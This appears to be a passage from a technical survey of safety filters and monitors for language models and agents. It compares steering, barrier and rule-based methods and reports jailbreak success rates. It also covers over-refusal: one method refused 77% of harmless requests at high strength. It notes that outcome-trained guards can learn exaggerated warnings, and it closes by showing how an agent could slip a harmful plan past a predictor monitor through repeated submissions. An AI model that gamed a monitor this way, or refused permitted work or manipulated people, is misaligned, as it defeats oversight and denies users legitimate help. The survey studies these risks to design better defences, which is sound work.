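Karnik and Bansal also trained a simpler variant, which labels every token with the margin of the finished response. On Llama2-7b, the variant that uses the recursion, which they call the reinforcement-learning variant, flagged 98.5% of the offensive responses and let 75.0% of the inoffensive ones pass. The simpler variant flagged 96.0% and let 84.0% pass. Of two earlier methods, one flagged almost everything and the other almost nothing.

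Even at these rates, a large share of a monitor's alarms can be false when offensive responses are rare. Llama2-7b gave offensive responses to about 14% of the test prompts from BeaverTails, a collection designed to provoke harmful answers. In 1,000 responses to these prompts, a monitor with the reinforcement-learning variant's rates would flag about 139 of the 141 offensive ones and 215 of the 859 inoffensive ones, so about three in five of its alarms would be false.

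The table shows how that variant performed on all five models, averaged over three collections of prompts.

| Model | Average position of first correct warning | Offensive responses that steering made inoffensive | Offensive share of all responses, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Token 8 | 85% | 8.0%, 3.2% |
| Llama2-7b | Token 10 | 73% | 9.9%, 4.1% |
| Ministral-8B | Token 12 | 69% | 7.5%, 3.4% |
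| Falcon-7B | Token 7 | 54% | 3.9%, 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Token 12 | 67% | 1.9%, 1.7% |

The results for gpt-oss-20b are hard to reconcile. Correcting 67% of its offensive responses should have reduced their share to about 1% or less. Steering may have made some inoffensive responses offensive, or the model's responses may have varied between runs.

### What BRT-Align's results measure

The tweet classifier both defines failure and scores the results, so the experiments show that BRT-Align can predict and change the classifier's ratings, but not that those ratings are correct. One of the three collections, UltraSafety, contains 3,000 harmful instructions written to get past a model's safety training. The classifier rated at least 95% of every model's responses to them as safe. The models may have refused most of the requests, but the classifier could also rate polite instructions for making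 a weapon as safe. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that offensive language is only one kind of harm and say that other classifiers could replace this one.

The paper describes its value function as an estimate of the worst case, but the recursion has no maximum over actions and no minimum over disturbances. It follows the text the model would write on its own under greedy decoding. For the braking car, this is like computing whether the driver will hit the wall without checking whether the brakes could prevent it. A negative value therefore doesn't mean failure is unavoidable, and the successful steering confirms this. An offensive response is also still possible after a positive value if the model samples tokens at random.

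The steering rule is least-restrictive only in that it leaves responses with high values alone. When it intervenes, it seeks the highest value within the permitted distance rather than the smallest sufficient push. For Qwen2-1.5B, the maximum push was set to 100, although the largest activation at that layer had a length of only 80. A push that large may produce an activation unlike any in the training data, and the value network's estimates are least reliable for such activations.

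Some of the steered text also made little sense. Without steering, Llama2-7b continued the opening "Regardless of your current feelings, how would" with a request to imagine being a child who had been raped. With steering, the continuation was a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The classifier rated the second version as better, although the first may have been an appeal for sympathy.

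Karnik and Bansal measured coherence by how similar the response was to the prompt, with a maximum score of 1. Across all prompts, steering lowered Llama2-7b's score only slightly, from 0.617 to 0.605. On prompts that had produced offensive responses, steered responses scored 0.52, compared with about 0.60 for the two earlier methods. This measure can detect a change of subject but may miss a response that is on topic and makes no sense.

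### Barrier functions for text

A barrier filter limits how quickly a text may approach the classifier's threshold. The barrier h measures how far the text is from that limit. Miyaoka and Inoue introduced an early version, called CBF-LLM, in 2024. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes CBF-LLM as an add-on that filters out undesirable words to keep the text within limits such as a toxicity threshold.

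A text filter can limit the fraction of h lost with each token, as the racing filter did with V at each step. But unlike V, a score for the text so far does not by itself account for what may come next. "You are a complete and utter" may score as harmless even though most of the likely next words are insults. The filter can block those words, but the sentence may then end awkwardly.

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, intervene before the model has computed the probabilities of the next token. They treat the layers of the network as moments in time, so that each token's activation moves as it passes through them. Their filter adds control over the first token in the prompt and leaves the others to follow the model's usual rules. The barrier is

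h = γ − toxicity

where γ is now the highest permitted toxicity. The toxicity score depends on the last token's activation, which determines the next word. A push on the first token affects the last one only through the model's attention mechanism, which lets tokens influence one another. The push therefore changes how fast the last token moves but not, at that instant, where it is. This h has relative degree two, like the car's distance from the wall, so the filter needs a high-order barrier.

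Silvestre and colleagues prove that, for almost every choice of the model's attention weights, a suitable push on the first token exists wherever the proof requires one. The main condition is that, at every point outside the interior of the safe set, some small change in the last activation changes the toxicity score. The result is general, but it applies to an idealised model with continuous layers and pushes of unlimited size. They leave the design of the controller to others and report no experiments, so the effect on fluency is unknown.

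Their guarantee also lets toxicity come arbitrarily close to the threshold. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, use the same h but require it to stay above a margin ε. They do this with a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that grows without limit as h approaches the margin. One version is

log( h / (h − ε) )

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.4 when h is 0.3, and 4.6 when h is 0.101. The filter makes this penalty shrink whenever h is below a chosen target. Under the paper's assumptions, h then never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower.

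The margin can also allow for error in an approximation of the classifier. The method needs a smooth toxicity score, so engineers may have to replace the original classifier with a smooth approximation. If the two scores never differ by more than 0.04 and the filter keeps a margin of 0.1 on the approximation, the original score stays at least 0.06 below its threshold. The margin does not account for the original classifier's own errors in detecting harm.

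Singh and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated model with only two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 runs, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. The average control effort rose from 0.43 to 24.2. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3% broke the margin that the filter should maintain under the theorem, probably because the simulation updated the filter in steps, while the proof is for continuous control. Under the largest disturbances reported, 65% of runs with the new filter crossed the threshold, compared with 78% for the ordinary one.

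The toy model produces no readable text, so the experiment cannot show how that extra effort would affect a sentence. Singh and colleagues make no claim about the safety of deployed language models.

### BarrierSteer on working models

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) test a barrier filter on real language models in *Barrier Steering*. In their method, BarrierSteer, h is a neural network that takes an activation from the 20th layer and returns a positive number if it classifies the activation as safe. They train it on responses labelled safe or unsafe, giving every token the label of its response. If a harmful response begins with "Certainly", that word is therefore labelled unsafe, which can train the network to detect harmful responses early.

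At each token, the filter subtracts the previous activation from the current one and treats the difference as the proposed movement. If h is too low, a quadratic program finds the nearest movement that satisfies the barrier condition. When there are several barriers, such as one for violence and another for privacy, the filter merges them into a smooth function that is never higher than the lowest of them. The correction then has a direct formula, and it took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on Qwen2-1.5B.

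The theorem states that the correction satisfies the barrier condition under a simplified local model of how activations move. It does not prove that the rest of the network will turn the corrected activation into harmless words. Tran and colleagues say that the guarantee depends on the learned barrier matching the intended safety property and is not a worst-case guarantee for the text.

The researchers measured how often attackers could obtain harmful responses. The known attacks used nine methods that had also been used to produce training data, but they asked for harmful behaviours that were not in that data. The adaptive attack adjusted its prompts to the defence. The mathematics score is the percentage of correct answers on a standard test.

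| Model | Known attacks succeeding, before and after | Adaptive attacks succeeding, before and after | Mathematics score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 19.5%, 0% | 70%, 53% | 74.2, 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2%, 0.8% | 74%, 19.6% | 64.2, 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1%, 1.3% | 72%, 1.6% | 20.9, 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9%, 0.7% | 62%, 24.8% | 24.9, 13.0 |

Known attacks succeeded much less often, and three of the four models lost little mathematical ability. The fourth, Qwen2-1.5B, lost almost half its mathematics score, and reducing the steering strength to a tenth of the usual setting did not restore it. Adaptive attacks are a better test of safety against a determined attacker, and more than half of those on Gemma still succeeded. A filter that meets its barrier condition perfectly can still fail if the attacker finds a harmful response that the barrier scores as safe.

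Stronger steering made adaptive attacks on Qwen2-1.5B succeed even less often, but made the model less useful. At 100 times the usual strength, 2.7% of these attacks succeeded. At that strength, the model wrongly refused 77% of a set of harmless requests, up from 29% at the usual strength, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 55.7 to 37.8.

### A guarantee against unnecessary intervention

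Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this loss of usefulness in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. Their value V is the probability that the finished response will be safe, given the text so far and assuming the unfiltered model writes the rest. At each step, the filter draws a token from the model's usual distribution and accepts it if V would be at least the threshold c with that token added. Otherwise it draws again, up to a fixed number of times. If every candidate fails, it uses the one with the highest V.

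Einbinder and colleagues prove that if V is exact and an acceptable token always exists, filtering never lowers the probability of a safe response, and this probability is at least c at every point the text reaches. This guarantee is weak when c is 0.5, because the probability of an unsafe response can still be as high as 0.5.

They also limit how often the filter interferes with responses that would have been safe anyway. Suppose an unfiltered model writes 1,000 responses to a prompt, of which 100 are unsafe, and c is 0.5. Among the responses whose V falls below 0.5 at some point, more than half will turn out to be unsafe, because that is what the probability means. Since there are only 100 unsafe responses, this group can contain at most 100 safe ones. The filter therefore interferes with at most 100 of the 900 safe responses, or about 11%. If p is the proportion of safe responses, the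 general limit for a prompt is

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

Lowering c to 0.2 reduces the limit to 2.8%, while raising it to 0.8 increases it to 44%.

In practice, a neural network has to estimate V, and its errors can invalidate both results. Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit on unnecessary interventions by using a held-out set of safe responses to choose c, with a method related to conformal prediction. This limit protects the model's usefulness but doesn't restrict how many harmful responses get through, so a filter that never intervened would satisfy it.

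In tests on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, the method balanced safety and helpfulness better than three earlier methods. Its advantage came mainly from leaving safe responses alone, since it performed about as well as the others on unsafe ones. A single language model both supplied the safety labels for training and scored the results. BRT-Align also used the same judge for both.

### Why a high score is not harmlessness

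At best, these methods guarantee that a learned score stays above a threshold. Even that guarantee depends on assumptions that a working language model may not meet, such as continuous layers or an exact value function. The score can also be wrong about the text. A classifier trained to detect insults may give a high score to a polite scam, and one trained on requests for weapons may miss a wrong dose in a medical leaflet.

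Better labels could reduce such errors, but some harms depend on more than the text. Suppose two people ask a chatbot the same question about how to open a locked window from outside. One is locked out of her own house, and the other is a burglar. If the chatbot has no other information about them, its text and activations are the same in both conversations. A filter that uses only these must give both conversations the same score, so it will either allow both answers or block both, however it is trained.

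The system that BRT-Align models also ends too soon, because a reader may act on the text minutes or months after the response. The last margin in the recursion is the one at the final token, so nothing that happens later can lower V. To prevent the accident in the popcorn example, a filter would have to predict what the child will do and define failure as a fire in the kitchen.

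## Filters on AI agents that act in the world

A filter needs a model of the child as well as the chatbot to foresee the kitchen fire. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that filters for AI systems in general need to model people as well as the system. The effects of a system's output depend on how people respond, and their response changes what the system does next. A filter therefore has to predict harm over the whole interaction.

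### The person as part of the system

Bajcsy and Fisac describe the interaction as the kind of game used in reachability analysis. The AI system chooses what to say or do, and an imaginary opponent chooses the person's responses from those the designer considers possible.

If the designer assumes that the child will follow explicit instructions but may do anything they leave open, "Put it in a bowl" has a negative value, because the child might choose a metal one. "Put it in a microwave-safe bowl" has a positive value. If the designer assumes that the child might also ignore instructions, no reply is safe, and neither is silence, because the child might microwave a metal bowl anyway. The filter is therefore useful only if the designer assumes some cooperation.

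The analysis does not account for how likely each response is. Bajcsy and Fisac expect this to make the filter harder to misuse for manipulation and to protect people whose behaviour is unusual. It also makes the filter more cautious with everyone else.

Their safety theorem covers only states in which the AI system judges that a person may have come to harm, which they distinguish from states in which a person really has. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot may not detect that a remark has hurt someone. A system that never detected an injury could satisfy the theorem while injuring people.

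Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that the common sense of language models could narrow this gap. They showed GPT-4 a conversation in which an assistant had told a user to microwave popcorn in a bowl, and asked whether the user might have been harmed. GPT-4 replied that the bowl might not have been microwave-safe. They present this as anecdotal evidence. A filter would also need the warning before the user switched on the microwave. For the foreseeable future, they expect filters built from learned models to offer statistical assurances at best.

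### A guard that learns from outcomes

*From Refusal to Recovery* describes ReGuard, a working filter of this kind. ReGuard is a small language model, with about one billion parameters, that takes a text description of the situation, estimates the safety value of each action, and supplies a replacement when the agent's own action is unsafe. It learns by reinforcement learning with the discounted safety recursion, using a simulator that measures failure by outcomes such as a collision or an overspent budget.

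In the first of three settings, a simulated car travels at a constant 10 m/s past two round obstacles. Every half-second, the driver steers left, steers right or goes straight. The table shows the results when each guard or model steered the car by itself.

| What steered the car | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard given the exact position and heading | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, given only text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
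| Guard trained on one-step judgements by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| Guard trained to match the choices of the exact-state guard | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the guard that had exact state information. The two guards trained on judgements of single steps differed mainly in whether those judgements came from a language model, which was poor at predicting where a step would lead, or from the exact-state guard, whose choices already took the future into account. Training on single steps can work if the judge can predict their consequences, as with MONA's overseer.

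The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o is less informative because neither was trained for this task and newer models have overtaken both. ReGuard had also learned to reach the end of the track, so its success rate is not that of a policy trained only to avoid failure.

ReGuard's main weakness is that it overestimates its ability to recover. It approved 99% of the proposed actions after which its recovery would have succeeded, but also 44% of those after which its recovery would have failed. The safety theorem requires a monitor that never approves an action when recovery would fail, so it does not cover ReGuard, and the paper claims no formal guarantee.

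### An alarm that comes too late

The researchers then used ReGuard as a filter on three language models of different sizes that were steering the car. Without retraining, the same guard gave all three models higher success rates than any other filter they tested.

One of the other filters used a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, a safety classifier for language models. The monitor was trained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure, and it stopped the simulation when it predicted one. This filter had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended runs before the cars crashed. The cars reached the end no more often than without a filter.

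Giving this monitor a recovery policy hardly helped, even with the one that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout, because the monitor switched to it too late. The car moves 5 m between decisions, and its tightest turn has a radius of 12 m. If it is heading for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 10 m, it must start turning at least 8.4 m from the obstacle's edge to avoid a collision.

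| Distance from the edge | Distance after going straight | Next-step monitor | Filter with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m | 8 m | Approves | Turns the car |
| 8 m | 3 m | Approves | Should never get here |
| 3 m | Collision | Raises the alarm | Should never get here |

At 3 m, even a perfect driver would hit the obstacle. A better recovery policy can't compensate for a monitor that checks only one step ahead, so designers have to build the two together.

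### Shopping and giving advice

The second setting is a simulated online shop. The agent can remove up to five items from a cart, and the total at checkout must not exceed $50. Suppose a smaller cart contains items costing $40, $30, $25 and $10, and the agent can remove only two. Removing the $10 item first lowers the total from $105 to $95 but makes overspending unavoidable. The agent can then remove only one more item, and even removing the $40 item would leave a total of $55.

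ReGuard brought seven of eight test carts within budget, the same number as GPT-4o. Three smaller models did so for four or five. Eight carts are too few for a precise comparison, and the test did not measure whether the user still got the items they most wanted.

In the third setting, the guard can advise the driver, which is another language model, but cannot steer the car. One version of the driver follows only advice that sounds urgent. ReGuard gave advice only when it classified the driver's intended action as unsafe.

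| Driver | Success without and with ReGuard | Failure without and with ReGuard | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9%, 64.2% | 54.7%, 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | 26.4%, 41.6% | 67.8%, 57.1% | 72.4% |

The researchers had given the guard the correct steering action in its instructions, so the experiment mainly tested how well it could persuade the driver. In a separate test, where the guard gave advice at every step, the ordinary driver succeeded in 84.9% of runs with the trained guard and 82.4% with an untrained version of the same model that was given the same answers. Training helped more with the driver who needed urgency, raising success from 42.9% to 53.3%.

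With that driver, ReGuard emphasised the danger and wrote the steering command in capitals. This helps near a real obstacle, but training a guard only on outcomes does not favour honest warnings over exaggerated ones. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that someone could manipulate people by using the same modelling of how they respond.

Training also requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and many of the tasks people give agents have no such simulator. Each guard learns a single definition of failure, so a new rule would require more training. Each of the three guards took between 66 and 150 hours to train on one graphics processor.

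### Refusal and recovery

Most filters on language models respond to danger by refusing. Refusing is safe when someone asks a chatbot for instructions to build a bomb, because the person doesn't get them and the chatbot has nothing left to do. But the simulated car cannot brake, so it will drive into the obstacle if its guard declines to steer.

Many digital tasks are more like driving a car than replying in a chat, because stopping partway can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new system, deleting each old record after copying it. If a filter stops the agent halfway, neither system has a complete list. Database software avoids this with transactions, which either finish completely or undo everything they have done. A filter can apply the same principle by checking, before the first deletion, that the agent will be able to restore the old records after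 every later step. The filter then has a verified fallback, which is to stop the agent and have the old records restored.

In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) compare stopping an agent with warning it. Their monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination of facts followed another in recorded runs, and uses these frequencies to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both responses in simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

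| Response | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent was safer and more productive than halting it at a threshold of 0.5. Halting at 0.9 prevented most unsafe behaviour but also most of the work. However, a warning has no guaranteed effect, because the agent can ignore it, as airline pilots can ignore TCAS.

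Halting can even cause the harm it is meant to prevent. One safety rule in *ProbGuard* forbids the agent from leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the monitor halts the agent in the hallway, the stove stays on, and the agent breaks the rule once it has been away for more than ten minutes. The agent should instead go back to the kitchen or switch the stove off remotely. *ProbGuard* mentions both options.

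ProbGuard estimates whether the agent will probably stay safe if it behaves as it did in the recorded runs, whereas a standard safety filter checks whether a fallback could still keep it safe. An agent that often leaves the stove on will therefore trigger alarms as soon as it starts cooking, although it could easily switch the stove off. Such early alarms are useful only if safe runs rarely trigger them. In simulated driving, the monitor gave up to 38.7 seconds' warning of a collision at a threshold of 0.7, but it also flagged every safe run. At 0.3 it flagged no safe runs, and its longest warning was 15.8 seconds.

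The method comes with a statistical guarantee, but the experiments used 30 recorded runs for each task or driving scenario. For the household tasks, the full guarantee would have required at least 530 runs. The guarantee also assumes that the yes-or-no facts contain everything about the past that affects the future, and more data cannot ensure that this is true.

### Rules for agents that use tools

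A simpler approach is to write down rules for what an agent must not do. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules. Each rule has an event, a condition and a response. For example, before any money transfer, the system checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm.

In tests with a simulated household robot, rules written by Wang and colleagues stopped every hazardous task in all ten categories. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules in place. But the researchers wrote them from detailed descriptions of the risks, so this result is weak evidence about hazards nobody has described. Rules that a language model wrote from a few examples caught about 71% of the risky cases.

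One rule lets the robot pour water only onto things on a list of what may get wet, such as a houseplant but not a laptop. Checking only the next action is enough here, because a robot holding a full mug can safely stand still. One-step rules work well when a single action does the harm and skipping it is safe. They would not have protected the shopping budget, because the step that caused the failure was a removal that lowered the total.

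Writing rules by hand takes time, and organisations already have policies in long documents. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from these documents and translate them into temporal logic, the notation used for shields. When an agent proposes an action, a second agent gathers the relevant facts and checks the action against the rules that apply. ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the rules that agents had broken in a collection of recorded runs.

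Live tests were harder. When an unguarded agent completed a task on GitLab, a site for software projects, it complied with the policies 22.8% of the time. ShieldAgent raised this to only 50.7%, though that was the highest rate of any method in the comparison.

Chen and colleagues based their test for allowing an action on control barrier functions. The system scores how well the situation fits the rules with and without the action, and allows the action if the difference is above a fixed threshold. This only partly resembles a barrier function, because a fixed threshold permits the same drop in score everywhere, even at the edge of the safe set. The score also measures compliance with rules, not whether a safe action will be available later, so the proof for barrier functions does not apply.

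### Proof from a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, sets a much higher standard. It calls for a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. In safety-filter terms, these are the dynamics, the failure set and the monitor.

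A run-time filter could also use such proofs. An agent would submit each action with a proof that a fallback could still prevent failure afterwards, and the filter would reject any action whose proof failed the check. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is very hard, so a powerful AI system that nobody trusts could write the proofs and a small program that engineers understand could check them.

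Suppose an agent proposes a change to a bank's payment software, and the specification requires that no account become overdrawn. The program's rules provide an exact model, so a proof could cover every possible sequence of payments. The proof would not cover a clerk being tricked into entering a payment to a fraudster unless the model also included the clerk, the fraudster and what they might say to each other.

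Mathematics can prove things only about a model, never about the world, so the framework defines its guarantee relative to a world model. The difficulty is then to build a model accurate enough for the guarantee to be useful. Engineers can do this for software and for some machines. But for an agent that negotiates with strangers by email, nobody knows how to write a model that covers everything the strangers might do and still lets the agent act.

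Engineers can partly protect against a wrong model by comparing its predictions with what happens and switching to a fallback when the two disagree, as the quadrotor did above the fan. This works only if the disagreement appears early enough for the fallback to help. If an error in a model of human biology first shows up as an epidemic, switching to a fallback will not undo the damage.

### A predictor that vets actions

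Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI proposal relies on the non-agentic predictor described earlier, whereas the other framework requires proofs. The predictor serves as the monitor by forecasting the consequences of actions the agent could take.

The theory of safety filters helps specify what the predictor should estimate. The harm that follows an action depends on what the agent does next, which depends on what the filter will allow. Suppose an agent is about to switch on the stove. A fire is fairly likely if nobody supervises the agent afterwards, but very unlikely if the filter will later make it switch the stove off. To estimate the risk of the first action, the predictor would have to predict its own later decisions.

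A safety filter avoids this circle by estimating how much harm would follow if the fallback took over immediately after the action. With the stove, almost no harm would follow, so the agent may cook. With an email containing instructions for making a poison, the harm would be large, because no fallback can take back what the recipient has read. Even with a good predictor, someone must still provide the fallback.

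Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor's training gives it no incentive to skew its estimates. This is their reply to the objection that a predictor connected to an agent is simply part of a larger agent. The predictor's training does not restrain the agent, which may still try to get a harmful plan approved.

That matters because the agent can try more than once. Suppose the predictor approves one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that submits a single harmful plan will almost certainly fail. If it submits 10,000 versions and the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Cautious estimates of harm, which Bengio and co-authors have also proposed, would make such errors rarer but would also block more harmless plans. The filter could instead limit the number of attempts and hand control to the fallback after, say, three rejections. An agent with a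 harmful plan would then have at most a 0.03% chance of getting it approved before losing control, if it could not first test its plans on a copy of the predictor.
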